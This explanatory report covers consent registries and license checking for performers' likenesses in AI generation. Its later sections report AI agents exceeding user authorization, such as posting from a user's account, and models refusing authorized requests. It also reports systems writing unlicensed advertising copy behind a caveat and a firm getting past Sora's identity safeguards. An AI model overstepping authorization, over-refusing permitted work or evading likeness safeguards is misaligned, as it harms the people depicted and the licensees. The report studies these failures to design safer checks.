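A common remedy is to keep a second copy of the metadata in a registry and recognise the file from its content. A watermark hides an identifier in the image, while a fingerprint is a short code computed from the image, which should stay the same after resizing or compression. Fingerprints can collide, though. Balan and colleagues estimate the probability that at least two of *n* images share the same 64-bit code as

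*P*(*n*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*²/2^65),

which reaches about 50% at 5 billion images. That is the chance of one collision somewhere in the whole collection, so any particular lookup is much safer than it sounds. But the internet holds far more than 5 billion images, and the older fingerprinting method they criticise also confuses images that differ only slightly. A wrong match could attach the actor's permission to a photograph of somebody else.

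All of these methods start from an existing file, which is a serious limitation for likenesses. Suppose a stranger types the actor's name into a generator and asks for a video about hair loss. The model learned the actor's face during training, so it doesn't visit the talent agency's website or open a photograph that might carry instructions, and the new video has no entry under any fingerprint. Only a consent registry (a database of consent records that software can query) with entries for people can help.

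| Where the record is kept | After someone copies a file | When a generator makes a new image from text |
|---|---|---|
| Website instructions | They don't apply to the copy on another site | The generator visits no site |
| File metadata | It survives until a platform or screenshot removes it | There is no source file to read |
| Registry of files | It works if the watermark or fingerprint matches | The new image matches nothing |
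| Registry of people | It is unaffected | It works if the generator identifies the person and asks |

The last condition is hard to meet. A system can easily look up a name in a prompt, but it is harder to identify someone from a description such as "the woman from the moisturiser advert", and harder still to detect an accidental lookalike. Even so, a registry of people is the only one of the four that covers the case most performers worry about.

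### What C2PA and Content ARCs can carry

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the most widely adopted metadata standard for tracing a file's history. A C2PA manifest is a signed list of statements about a file, such as which tools someone used to make it. The signature lets software detect later changes, but it doesn't prove that the statements are true.

The manifest can also carry permissions. According to Balan and colleagues, it can record permission or refusal for AI training separately from other AI uses, and for generative uses separately from analysis. The IPTC's equivalent field for photographs can only record a refusal. The C2PA permission statement has since moved from the core standard into an extension that a separate group maintains.

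These permissions concern the file, and whoever holds the rights in the file normally grants them. A photographer could mark a portrait "AI training allowed" without asking the actor in the picture, so a developer shouldn't treat the mark as permission to use the actor's face.

Passoja (2026), in *Current Law and the Metaverse*, proposes filling this gap. The sample manifest in these slides has fields for a performer's name and union number, a reference to an identity check, the production and the company that hired the performer. For 3D avatars, Passoja notes, existing formats can record a change of owner but not whether the person depicted agreed. Passoja wants the file to carry a reference that any platform can use to look up the person's current consent. This is sensible, because the reference stays valid when the consent changes. (Passoja also has an interest in the idea, holding two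 patents on identity and rights management.)

Passoja's proposal comes from personal experience. In 2014, Activision hired the actor to play a Belgian geneticist in a *Call of Duty* game, then used the same likeness for a character in the game's competitive multiplayer mode. Passoja received the scan and session fees, and describes the reuse as legal because it was technically part of the same project. A consent field would have prevented the reuse only if the contract had distinguished the game's story from its multiplayer mode.

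Content ARCs, the framework that Balan and colleagues propose, combines many of these parts. The letters refer to three phases:

- Authenticity identifies a file and its history, using C2PA together with a watermark or fingerprint.
- Rights attaches a license in a format such as ODRL. A signed file or shared ledger records who has issued and withdrawn licenses.
- Compensation pays the rights holder, possibly through automatic payments triggered by each use.

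The framework relies on contracts for enforcement and doesn't lock the files. It is meant to license copyrighted material for AI training, so it has the same problem that its records describe files. Payment is also harder in training than in likeness licensing. To pay contributors fairly, a developer would have to work out which of billions of training images influenced a result, and Balan and colleagues acknowledge that no method of establishing cause works at that scale. A company using the actor's replica can count the videos. The ledger of issued and withdrawn licenses is therefore the part most worth borrowing.

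### The Human Consent Standard

On May 12, 2026, RSL Media launched the Human Consent Standard, which extended RSL from web pages to people. The actress Cate Blanchett had founded the group with Nikki Hexum, Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther. The standard's terms apply to "abstract legal entities, rather than to individual digital assets", as quoted in the essay *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes*. The specification was public at launch but not yet final, according to heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*.

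The standard covers creative work, identity, fictional characters and marks such as logos (RSL Media, 2026). Identity includes a person's name, image, voice, movement and "other signature or personal attributes". The public registry opened at the European Parliament on June 23 with only identity, and the other areas were to follow.

RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) describes a registry that translates people's permissions into signals that software can read. A person creates a Human Consent ID, verifies their identity, and sets their permissions. AI systems can then check the signals before using the person's likeness. Registration is free, and someone with an agent or manager can direct requests to that representative.

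The choices work like a traffic light. Green allows a use, red prohibits it, and yellow allows it only on conditions "like permission, credit, payment, or limits", according to Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*. For yellow entries, the standard provides for a link to an outside server where the parties can arrange a license. Human Consent Foundation was previously called RSL Media, and changed its name to avoid being mistaken for a licensing organisation. Even before launch, RSL Media's *About RSL* emphasised that the standard doesn't negotiate or administer rights.

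The colours don't carry enough detail to represent the skincare license. If the actor chooses yellow, the entry shows that there are conditions and whom to ask, which would help with the stranger's hair-loss video, but it doesn't show that this company already has permission to make moisturiser advertisements until February 2027. If the actor chooses red to discourage strangers, a generator that checks only the registry will block the licensed advertisements too.

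The actor needs two records, a public declaration addressed to everyone and a private agreement with one licensee. The generator should check the declaration by default and let a verified agreement override it for the uses that agreement covers. The agreement can stay confidential if the registry confirms only that the company has a valid license for that type of use. Publishing the full terms would let every rival see what the actor had agreed to.

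The standard's weakest point so far is adoption. The foundation's website lists ten individuals, the talent agency CAA and the Music Artists Coalition as supporters. None of them is an AI developer. One launch announcement quoted praise from the co-chief executive of Flawless, which makes AI tools for film editing, but he did not commit to checking the registry. Neither launch announcement named any company that checks it. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Help Protect Your Likeness* also found no apparent way to make AI firms comply.

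The older RSL standard has an advantage here because Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, supports it and can block a crawler at the network level. Only a video generator's own deployer is in a similar position between the generator and its users.

### Whether there is a right to declare

*Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* raises the more basic objection that, although instructions to crawlers rest on copyright, which the law clearly defines, the right people assert in the Human Consent Registry is "nowhere to be found in U.S. intellectual property law". The actor Matthew McConaughey's lawyers faced the same lack of a defined right when they tried to register his likeness as a trademark in January 2026, and they acknowledged that the strategy was untested.

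RSL Media's reply is "Standards come first. Laws follow." It argues that if enough people publish their permissions, honouring them will become normal practice, and courts and legislators will build on it. In two of its historical examples, though, the legal right existed before there was an efficient system for managing it. RSL Media claims that SoundExchange, which collects royalties for digital radio, began before the rules for digital radio, but Congress created the underlying right in 1995 and SoundExchange dates from 2000. Creative Commons licenses relied on copyright that already existed.

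A stronger reply is that the objection is mostly about federal law, whereas state law was enough for Lehrman's and Sage's claims over their cloned voices to proceed. The right existed before the registry, though a declaration may cover more than a given state protects. A red entry covers "movement" and personal attributes that some states don't protect, and a satirist may be free to ignore the entry.

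The law firm Venable points out in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) that the standard is voluntary and gives nobody a new right to sue, but that a registry entry documents what the person wanted. The firm adds that if the NO FAKES Act passes, a company's failure to check the registry might help show that it knowingly disregarded someone's rights.

Contracts could give the registry legal force sooner. The skincare license could require the company to use only generators that check the actor's entry. The company would then be liable for choosing one that didn't, regardless of publicity law.

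### Limits in the person's own words: Sora

OpenAI tried a simpler system in Sora, the video app it launched in September 2025. A user could record a short video of themselves, speaking and moving their head, to create a "cameo" that Sora could place in new scenes. They chose who could use it: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see any video containing their cameo, including other people's unpublished drafts, and delete it or withdraw access.

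These settings controlled who could use a face but not what for. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider who had opened her cameo to everyone, found that strangers were using it in fetish videos. Within days of the launch, OpenAI added a text box for restrictions. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, suggested examples like keeping a cameo out of political commentary or stopping it from saying a certain word. Users could also add instructions about what to include, such as an item of clothing to wear in every video.

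Plain language suits people who will never fill in an ODRL form, and it can express limits that no menu includes. "Don't make me look stupid" is a clear wish, but it is at least as hard to apply as "warm and sincere", and a user writing it had no rubric and no licensee to negotiate with. Few users would have thought to exclude the videos that Notopoulos found. A better design would start with restrictive limits and let the user remove them.

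Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that it got past Sora's identity safeguards within 24 hours by using public footage of executives and entertainers to impersonate them.

OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" after Cameo, a company that sells personalised celebrity videos, won a court order over the name. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora, and it closed the app the following month. The restrictions people had written existed only in OpenAI's settings, so they did not work with other generators and, unlike entries in a registry, could not outlast the app.

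### False entries and rival claims

An impostor who registers someone else as green invites strangers to use that person's face, while one who registers them as red blocks work they have licensed. The false permission is worse because the victim may not discover it until the videos have spread. A registry could accept a refusal after a light check but require much stronger proof, such as a live interview or confirmation from a known agent, before publishing a permission. It should also notify the person's representative of any change and wait a few days before applying it, unless the change is a refusal. Refusals should take effect immediately, with a quick appeal for licensees who suspect a fake.

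Names are poor identifiers because people share them. "Steve McQueen" is the name of both an American film star who died in 1980 and a living British director. If the director chose red and the actor's estate chose yellow, a generator searching by name could apply one man's choice to the other. Consent IDs distinguish the two inside the registry, but the user who types the name doesn't know the ID. When a name has several entries, the generator should ask which person the user means and, if that is still unclear, apply the strictest entry.

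Matching faces would avoid some of these errors, but it would still have trouble with identical twins and would require a large biometric database. Gizmodo already cautions that people who register are handing over a lot of personal data, and a leaked face template is harder to replace than a password.

Other conflicts involve parties who do have rights. Meta's use of Kristen Bell's voice for Princess Anna involved both Bell's rights and Disney's. The Human Consent Standard's separate categories for identity and characters help, but Venable points out that the standard doesn't specify how to treat jointly owned works or studio-owned characters. Hutiri and colleagues give a musical example. The singer Grimes permits AI versions of her voice only with a user's original material, so a request for "Rolling in the Deep" in her voice fails under her own terms. It also fails because the song has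 no entry.

A use should require consent from everyone whose rights it involves. This rule is harder to apply when two people claim the same right, such as siblings who disagree about a dead parent's voice. A registry can't decide who inherited the right, so it should mark the entry as disputed until a court or the family settles the matter. Generators should treat a disputed entry as a refusal.

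An entry can also be genuine even though the person who made it didn't want to. Venable warns that employers might make broad AI permissions a condition of work. A private agreement limited to one production would give the employer everything it needs, so unions should resist any contract that requires a performer to change their public setting.

Competing systems make this harder. HAND ID, a registry for celebrities who want to license their likenesses, launched in 2024. In July 2026, Authentic Interactions (2026), a San Francisco company, announced another open standard, the Digital Likeness Directive. An actor who registers with two services at different times may leave contradictory instructions, and a deployer could choose to consult the more permissive service.

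A single global database would fix the contradictions, but it would give its operator enormous power, and Balan and colleagues consider it impractical for media files. They suggest linked registries with a shared query point, possibly on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A blockchain would make it hard to alter old entries secretly, but it wouldn't show whether the person who made an entry had the right to make it. Permanent storage is also a drawback when the data concerns someone's identity.

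Who runs the database matters more than its technology. A company that sells replicas earns money when people say yes, so it shouldn't control the settings. A union has the right incentives but represents only its members, and a government registry would cover only its own country. A nonprofit such as the Human Consent Foundation is probably the best available host for the public declarations, as long as it doesn't come to depend on fees from AI developers. Unions and talent agencies could verify their own members and clients and pass on the results in a shared format.

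Whoever runs the registry should let people see how others use their entries. In the registry that Hutiri and colleagues propose, rights holders can retrieve reports on the queries made about them. An actor could see, for example, that a generator had queried the entry for their face 300 times in a week. The reports would need some delay or grouping, however, because a studio's query could reveal that it is casting a film it hasn't announced.

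## Checking a request against the license

Suppose the skincare company's consent record is complete, the video generator can read it, and a marketing employee requests a new advertisement. The deployer's software must compare the request with the record and either allow it, refuse it, or hold it until somebody answers a question.

### Five checks and one rule

The software can do this in five steps:

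1. Identify whose likeness it is. This includes every recognisable person in the prompt and in any uploaded photograph, video or recording.
2. Establish who may permit its use. This is usually the person depicted, but it may be an estate, and a film character may need the studio's permission as well.
3. Look for a license that covers every attribute of the request, such as the product, medium, territory and tone. The requester must also be the licensee or someone working for it.
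4. Confirm from a current source that the license will be in force when the use takes place.
5. Compare the finished output with the same terms before releasing it.

The software should allow a use only if, for each person whose likeness appears in it, at least one valid license satisfies all the constraints at the time of use. Otherwise it should refuse or ask. More formally, for a use *u* at time *t*:

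allow(*u*) ⇔ for every person *p* in *u*, there is a license *L* such that *L* is valid for *p* at *t*, and *u* satisfies every constraint in *L*.

A single license must cover every part of a request. Suppose the skincare company signs a second license that lets it use the actor's voice in radio advertisements for shampoo. A program might pool the permitted products (moisturiser and shampoo) and the permitted media (online video and radio) and allow any combination. It would then allow four kinds of advertisement, although the actor agreed to only two. A radio advertisement for the moisturiser, for example, would pass even though neither license covers it.

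Each check can come out as yes, no or unclear. A no on any term rules out that license. If one term is unclear and the rest are satisfied, the software should ask. It should never count "unclear" as a yes, an easy mistake in a program that only looks for violations.

If the software concludes that no recognisable person appears in the video, the rule's condition "for every person" is satisfied automatically, and the software has no reason to look for a license. That is the right result for a synthetic performer, but if the first check misses a real person, the software also skips the next three checks.

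Software can also recognise that somebody is present and then use the wrong person's record. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Whose record is this?*, tested this with models that answer questions about people from a store of images and notes. They took a true note, such as one saying that Alice visited Kyoto, attached it to the wrong person, changed nothing else, and checked whether the model used it in its answer. After local changes of this kind, Qwen3-VL-8B used the misplaced notes in 22% of cases and Gemma-3-4B-IT in 64%. Both are small models, and the study concerned personal facts rather than consent. A deployer that holds licenses for hundreds of actors could similarly apply one actor's license to another actor's face.

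Mao and colleagues also tried a filter that checked each note before the model could see it. With Qwen, it reduced the exposure of misplaced notes from 44% to 3%, but it also reduced the correct use of valid notes from 86% to 61%. They point out that matching identifiers, securely attached to the person and the record, would avoid the need to judge by appearance. A deployer can do this for replicas in its own library by storing the actor's ID with each one, but it still has to recognise faces in material that users upload.

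The second check has to treat each right separately. Venable notes that the categories in the Human Consent Standard fall under different laws, with different rules on ownership, duration and transfer. A studio may own a character outright but have permission to use the actor's face for only a year. Software that stores one "rights holder" for the whole video could miss that this permission has expired.

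### Hutiri and colleagues' architecture

Hutiri and colleagues have published the most developed design for checking requests against a license at the moment of generation. A User Intent Agent reads the prompt and identifies what the user wants and any specific people or works the user mentions. An Opt-in Agent determines whether rights attach to them, queries a Consent Registry and compares the result with the request. If the request meets the conditions, the Opt-in Agent unlocks generation, and the system logs the output and any later downloads.

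To compare a request with a rights holder's conditions, the design sorts the parts of the prompt into three types:

- Descriptors state the main thing the user wants, such as a song or a person.
- Transformations change it, for instance by putting it in somebody's style or voice.
- Qualifiers concern the result's quality, purpose or distribution, such as "for an Instagram post".

Descriptors and transformations can be generic ("anime") or specific ("Studio Ghibli"), and a descriptor can also be the user's original material. Only specific references have a rights holder who could set conditions. For a generic request, the system could suggest artists who have opted in.

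Their Grimes example, a request for "Rolling in the Deep" in her voice, goes through the system as follows:

1. The User Intent Agent extracts the song as a specific descriptor and Grimes's voice as a specific transformation.
2. The Opt-in Agent identifies one as a song and the other as an artist, and queries the registry for both.
3. The registry has no entry for the song. For Grimes, it returns that her voice is permitted as a specific descriptor, and that users may combine it with original descriptors.
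4. The Opt-in Agent finds no permission for transformations in Grimes's entry, so it rejects the request. It doesn't need to consider the song, though the missing entry would have led to a refusal anyway.
5. The User Intent Agent passes this on and guides the user towards a request that Grimes does permit, such as using her voice with the user's own recording and lyrics.

The result is right, but the fourth step is less reliable than it seems. If a user uploads their own song and asks for Grimes's voice on it, the voice presumably counts as a transformation again. Read literally, the entry would block that request too, although Hutiri and colleagues say that Grimes permits it. The request and the consent record have to use the same categories, and in this example the categories differ slightly.

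The last step is the most useful part of the design for licensing because a user whose request is refused also learns what they can do instead. The skincare company's employee could similarly learn that the license doesn't cover a radio spot but does cover a paid online video.

Hutiri and colleagues proposed the architecture with a case study, and they acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately such a system could verify requests. Their checks also focus on the user's request. A prompt might use the singer's voice within the license terms and still produce a song with a recognisable melody that nobody licensed. The fifth check, on the finished output, therefore has to be separate.

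### Ren's pilot with one licensed face

Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, tested whether deployed AI systems could do the central part of this job. For the pilot, Ren signed a consent for the use of Ren's likeness and submitted 1,014 requests to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi through their ordinary web interfaces. Each request was written as if from an invented company's marketing team and asked to use the person in an attached image either as a speaker portrait in a conference program or in a paid online advertisement for a skincare product.

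Ren used six versions of the license record that accompanied the request, from a license granted for the exact purpose to a note in which the requester claimed that the person had agreed verbally. In most runs, the prompt also included a rule that permitted the use of a real person's likeness only if that person had agreed to the stated purpose and the permission was valid "at the time of the request". The system had to answer ALLOW, BLOCK or REQUEST_VERIFICATION.

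In a smaller set of runs, Ren left out the rule and asked the system to write a caption and a brief for generating the advertisement's image. The prompt still included the license record, but only "for reference".

| License record | Right answer | Allowed with the rule (main English test) | Wrote the material without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted for this purpose | Allow | 60 of 60 | 15 of 15 |
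| No record found | Ask | 0 of 60 | 4 of 15 |
| Refused by the person | Block | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| Granted only for the other purpose | Block | 0 of 60 | 3 of 15 |
| Granted, then withdrawn | Block | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| No record, but a claim of verbal permission | Ask | 0 of 60 | 5 of 15 |

With the rule, the systems never allowed an unlicensed use. Ren repeated the test with more conversational wording, with an edited photograph, and in Chinese on the two Chinese systems. Across all these versions, the systems allowed the use in none of the 540 runs without valid authorization.

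The systems did differ in how they handled missing or unverified permission. ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of the 24 runs where that was the right answer, and Claude in 12. Gemini, Qwen and Kimi mostly blocked the request, asking for verification in only five to seven runs each. Blocking is safe for the person depicted, but a company that does have permission won't learn from the refusal that a document would solve the problem.

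Without the rule, the systems produced material for 12 of the 75 unauthorized requests. ChatGPT accounted for nine of these, writing the brief every time the record was missing, covered a different purpose or rested on a verbal claim, and adding a caveat about the license each time. The systems could read the same record correctly once the prompt included the rule, so a deployer should supply it with every request.

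The test of scope was fairly easy, though. A conference portrait and a skincare advertisement are obviously different purposes, and the record used the word "only" to limit the license to one of them. Ren didn't test anything like the sunscreen dispute, in which honest people could read the license either way. The 540 runs also covered only 180 distinct combinations of system and prompt, each tried three times.

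### From "AI-generated" to "no real person"

Ren's second experiment added a provenance record to the prompt. One image was a camera photograph of Ren. The other was a new portrait, still recognisably Ren, that ChatGPT had generated from that photograph. The portrait's record accurately stated that an AI model had generated it. The prompt still included the rule, and there was no license, so the right answer was always to ask for verification.

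| What the prompt included, with no license on record | Photograph | AI-generated portrait | Total allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provenance record | 0 of 15 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 29 |
| A provenance record | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 30 |
| A provenance record naming the requester as copyright holder | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 30 |

(One run failed for technical reasons.) Every system except Claude allowed the use at least once. In all 13 false allows, the system gave the same reason, which amounts to this argument:

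1. The rule applies only to the likenesses of real people.
2. The image is AI-generated.
3. Therefore it doesn't show a real person.
4. Therefore nobody's permission is needed.

The third step doesn't follow, because "AI-generated" describes how somebody made the file, not who viewers will recognise in it. A painted portrait of the actor is also made without a camera, but it still shows a real person. The license record in Ren's prompts even referred to "the person shown in the attached image".

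In 9 of the 13 cases, the reply that allowed the use also marked it as not authorized, so the systems hadn't mistaken the provenance record for a license. They had read the license record correctly but disregarded it because they had already judged wrongly whose likeness it was. When the license record contained an explicit refusal, adding provenance made no difference, and the systems allowed 0 of 30 requests.

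Naming the requester as copyright holder adds a second confusion because, as in the Lovo case, owning a recording or picture doesn't give someone the right to use the likeness of the person in it. But the increase from five to eight "allow" decisions is small enough to be chance, and Ren labelled that condition exploratory.

This mistake is particularly bad for licensed likenesses, because everything a licensee makes with a digital replica is AI-generated. Suppose someone downloads one of the skincare company's videos, with an accurate provenance record attached, and uploads it to another generator as a reference. As the industry labels such files more reliably, careless checks will more often misclassify the actor as fictional. An advertiser could make the same mistake and treat the actor's replica as a synthetic performer, which needs no license, even though viewers would recognise the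 actor.

Ren recommends writing the policy to cover any depiction of an identifiable person, including AI-generated and edited ones, and identifying the person depicted before considering where the file came from. Both suggestions are sensible and easy to adopt, but the pilot didn't test whether they work. A deployer could also withhold the provenance record from the model until it has identified the person.

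The pilot shows that this failure exists but can't establish how common it is. It had one subject and one AI-generated portrait, and a famous face might produce different results. The license and provenance records were text in a prompt, so no system had to verify a signature or query a registry. The systems returned decisions or written briefs and generated no images, video or audio. Ren alone made the final judgments on the free-form answers, working from codes proposed by Claude, one of the five systems tested. Ren is also involved in a commercial project with Volcengine on the authorized use of artists' likenesses, which gives Ren an interest in showing that such checks are needed. But the fixed answers needed no judgment to score, and Ren published the prompts, so others can repeat the test.

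### Four requests under the skincare license

The five checks are easier to assess on particular requests. Here are four that the skincare company's staff might submit.

| Request | Deciding check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A paid online video for a licensed moisturiser, to run in the United States in October 2026 | None fails | Allow, then check the finished video |
| A video for the new day cream with sun protection | Whether the product is covered | Ask |
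| A moisturiser video in which the actor mocks a rival's cream | Whether the tone is covered | Refuse as written |
| A moisturiser video made in February 2027 to run in March | Whether the license is in force | Refuse |

In the moisturiser video, the actor says, "Winter is hard on skin. Be kind to yours." The request comes from the licensee's own account, and the cream is on the agreed list. The medium, place and date all fit the license, and the parties accepted the line in their tone rubric, so the software can generate the video without contacting anybody. It should still check the result, because generators add things that nobody requested. If the actor appears in a white coat, viewers may take the advertisement as medical advice, so the software should hold the video.

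The sunscreen video doesn't clearly violate any term, but the product term is unclear, so the software should ask the actor's talent agent whether it covers sunscreen. If the parties had listed the licensed creams and left this one out, the software should refuse and explain that the company needs a new permission.

An impatient employee might describe the product as "moisturiser" and upload a picture of the sun cream. The text of the request would then satisfy every constraint. A check of the finished video could catch this by reading "SPF 50" on the tube.

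In the third script, the actor holds up a competitor's jar and says, "I've had warmer feelings about wallpaper paste." The script is an online advertisement for a licensed moisturiser and makes no medical or political claim. The examples in the tone rubric don't cover this joke, because they reject jokes aimed at the viewer and this one is aimed at another company. But mockery is hard to reconcile with "warm and sincere", and the actor may want to work for the rival one day. The software should refuse the script as written and suggest removing the rival. It could reasonably ask the actor about a milder comparison, such as "It's lighter than what I used before", though that would be true only if the actor had used another moisturiser.

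The fourth request is for a video in an advertisement that will run in March, but the company's permission to publish it ends on 28 February 2027. Software that checks only the submission date would treat the request as valid, because the license is in force throughout February. Ren's rule, applied literally, would also allow it, because it requires the authorization to be valid "at the time of the request". The rule should refer to the time of use.

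For this reason, the generator should ask for the planned dates before it makes anything. If the company says it expects to renew the license, the generator can save the script and wait for the renewal. The publishing tool should also check the license on the day of publication, because an employee could give February dates to the generator and then schedule the finished video for March.

### When an agent passes the work on

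Checking requests against the license is simpler when a marketing employee types them one at a time than when the company tells an AI agent to prepare the whole spring campaign. The agent might get scripts from one tool, send them to a video generator, have another tool translate them and then book advertising space. The license has to limit all of these steps, even though the actor signed it with the company and has never dealt with any of the tools.

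Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed what a user has authorized. They expanded 44 documented cases into a test set of 286 tasks called AuthorizationBench. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but first it posts a reply from the user's account without authorization, revealing sensitive code.

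The experiment consisted of 6,864 runs, covering every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks. The agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the configuration. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Completing the task did not show that an agent had stayed within its limits, because 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorized action.

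In matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A company that tests its marketing agent only against hackers would therefore miss much of the risk. For the skincare campaign, the pressure might come from a tight deadline or a folder of last year's advertisements that includes other products.

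These results look much worse than Ren's zero false allows, but the tasks were different. Ren's systems only had to compare a request with a license and choose an answer, while the agents in AuthorizationBench had to notice the limit while working on something else. This suggests that a deployer should have a separate check explicitly ask whether the license allows the use each time a marketing agent is about to use the likeness, rather than rely only on the license being in the agent's instructions.

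*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that a prompt can't enforce a policy because a model follows instructions only with some probability. Enforcement needs independent software that can stop an action before it takes effect. Better-behaved models are still useful because they attempt fewer actions that the software has to stop.

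An outside check can block an unauthorized request, but it can't make a model carry out an authorized one. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of nearly identical requests, one authorized and one not. Even when given the relevant permissions, the models failed to complete more than a third of the authorized requests. They often refused because the material seemed sensitive, regardless of the permissions. A generator that refuses every request involving a real face would be useless to the skincare company, even if the license check worked perfectly.

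License terms can also get lost between tools. Surapani and colleagues describe a main agent that summarises the user's task and passes a partial description to another agent, which then calls a tool with credentials that identify the software but not the person who gave permission. In the skincare campaign, "warm and sincere, moisturiser only, no medical claims" might reach the video generator as "friendly skincare video with our actor". The resulting video may then fall outside the license even though every tool followed its instructions.

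A tool without permission to use a likeness can also get around that limit by asking a tool that has it. Suppose the company's events agent has no access to the actor's replica, so it asks the video agent, which does, for a birthday greeting to a distributor. The video agent may treat the request as legitimate because it comes from another of the company's agents. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A message from another agent shouldn't count as proof of authorization. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends narrowing the permission at each hand-off and checking it again before every action that needs it.

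*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* puts the narrowing rule in mathematical form. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that a permission passed from a parent *p* to a child *c* meet conditions including these:

scope(*c*) ⊆ scope(*p*) and end date(*c*) ≤ end date(*p*).

The video generator can therefore receive permission for one moisturiser in Canada until December, but not for the whole skincare range or for a date after the license ends. The proposal applies the same idea to budgets. If the license caps the campaign at 400 videos, the agent can't let two generators make 400 each.

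If every hand-off obeys this rule, the last tool in the chain can't have wider permission than the first. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this link by link, assuming software verifies the permission at each one. It also requires the credential to carry the license terms, not just a name for them. A translation tool that doesn't have the license can't check a request against a credential labelled only "skincare license", but it can if the credential includes the product list, the territory and the end date.

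The tool that publishes the advertisement needs this information most, because the final action looks the same whether or not it was authorized. *Same Action, Different Justification* tested AI judges on pairs of cases that ended in the same action, reached by different routes. Judges that saw only the final action almost never told the two cases apart when the difference was in what an earlier agent had permission to delegate. An advertising platform that receives only the instruction "upload this video" has the same problem.

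AdCP, the Ad Context Protocol, already provides some of the necessary messages. Advertising agents can use it to look up the rights on offer for a person or brand, and the reply can list permitted uses, countries, excluded countries, existing exclusive deals and content restrictions. The protocol also has messages for approving a finished advertisement and for announcing that a permission has been revoked. An agent can apply the country list directly, but content restrictions such as "warm and sincere" are free text and still have to be interpreted.

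### Refusing, asking or proceeding with a warning

The software should refuse a request if a license term clearly excludes the use, and ask if the answer is uncertain. A radio spot is clearly outside the skincare license, so there is nothing to ask unless the company wants to buy more rights. When the software refuses a verified licensee, it should say which term excludes the use. It should not give that detail to a stranger, who has no claim to it and could use it to work out what the actor had agreed to.

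Some evidence suggests that asking helps. In runs by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. But agents weren't randomly assigned to ask, so some of the gap may come from tasks in which the limit was easier to notice. And 14% is still a high rate of unauthorized actions for agents that had checked something with the user.

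A likeness license also makes asking about limits harder than it was in that study. The AI agents there consulted the user who had set the limits, simulated by a program that always answered. In the skincare campaign, the company gives the instructions but the actor set the limits, so an AI agent that needs to know whether sunscreen is covered has to ask the actor's talent agent rather than its own user. The talent agent may take three days to reply, and the video has to wait until then.

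Asking for approval too often can make the answers worthless. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests wear people down until they approve without thinking. Surapani and colleagues add that people start granting broad permissions just to stop being asked. A talent agent who receives 50 emails about face creams may eventually widen the license out of fatigue by replying "anything in that range is fine".

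The software can avoid much of this by asking about types of use. If 200 scripts mention the day cream, it needs to ask only one question about that product. The answer should go into the consent record so that nobody has to ask again. Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of reviews per person and including known bad examples to see whether reviewers catch them. A deployer could do the same for its own staff, but it would need the talent agent's cooperation to send the agent such tests.

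Proceeding with a warning is the worst choice for anything the public might see because, as Ren observes, a caveat attached to a finished brief doesn't stop the use. In nine runs, ChatGPT noted the problem with the license and then wrote the advertisement anyway. Only the person who wanted the advertisement saw the warning, and they could delete it before passing the text on.

A warning is easier to defend while a project is still being planned. The software could help the company outline a sunscreen campaign, note that the actor hasn't agreed to it, and draw a storyboard with a plain stand-in figure. The talent agent could judge the idea just as well from the storyboard, and the company wouldn't have used the actor's face before getting permission.

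## Refusal when no license is on record

Most people have never licensed their likeness or told a registry what they permit. When a user asks a general-purpose generator to depict such a person, the software has no license terms to check the request against. The deployer therefore needs a default, which can be to refuse unless the person has given permission or to allow the request unless the person has objected.

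### The case for each default

Refusing to generate a person's likeness when no license is on record protects people who don't know they need protection. Suppose a pupil wants a realistic video of a teacher shouting insults at a class. If generators allow any likeness unless the person has objected, the teacher has to learn that they exist, find out which ones can copy a face from a school photograph, and object to each before the pupil uses it. Famous people have agents who can do this. The teacher will probably hear about the video only once it is circulating, too late for an objection to undo its effect on the class. Senator Chris Coons argues that every American should have the right to decide how others use their voice and likeness, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The teacher's case is a good reason not to limit that right to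 celebrities.

Permitting unlicensed likenesses protects uses that would be worthless if the subject controlled them. A mayor who took bribes won't license a satirical video about bribery. A biographer may want to illustrate an episode that the subject's family would rather forget. Someone making a birthday card that shows their father as an astronaut would spoil the surprise by asking him first. If the system refused, satirists could still draw the mayor by hand, but they would lose a tool that everyone else can use for less pointed material.

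The disagreement is about whether the person's wishes should decide if their likeness can be used. They should for advertising, so an advertiser with no record of permission has no basis for using the face. But satire shouldn't depend on them, because the video about bribery would be legitimate even if the mayor had explicitly refused. No single default for a person suits both cases, so the deployer should set the default by the type of use.

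| Request, with no record for the person | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An actor recommending a face cream | Refuse | An endorsement needs the person's permission |
| A realistic video of a teacher insulting pupils | Refuse | Viewers may believe it, and the teacher is a private person |
| A cartoon of a senator asleep on unread bills | Permit | It is satire, and nobody would mistake it for a recording |
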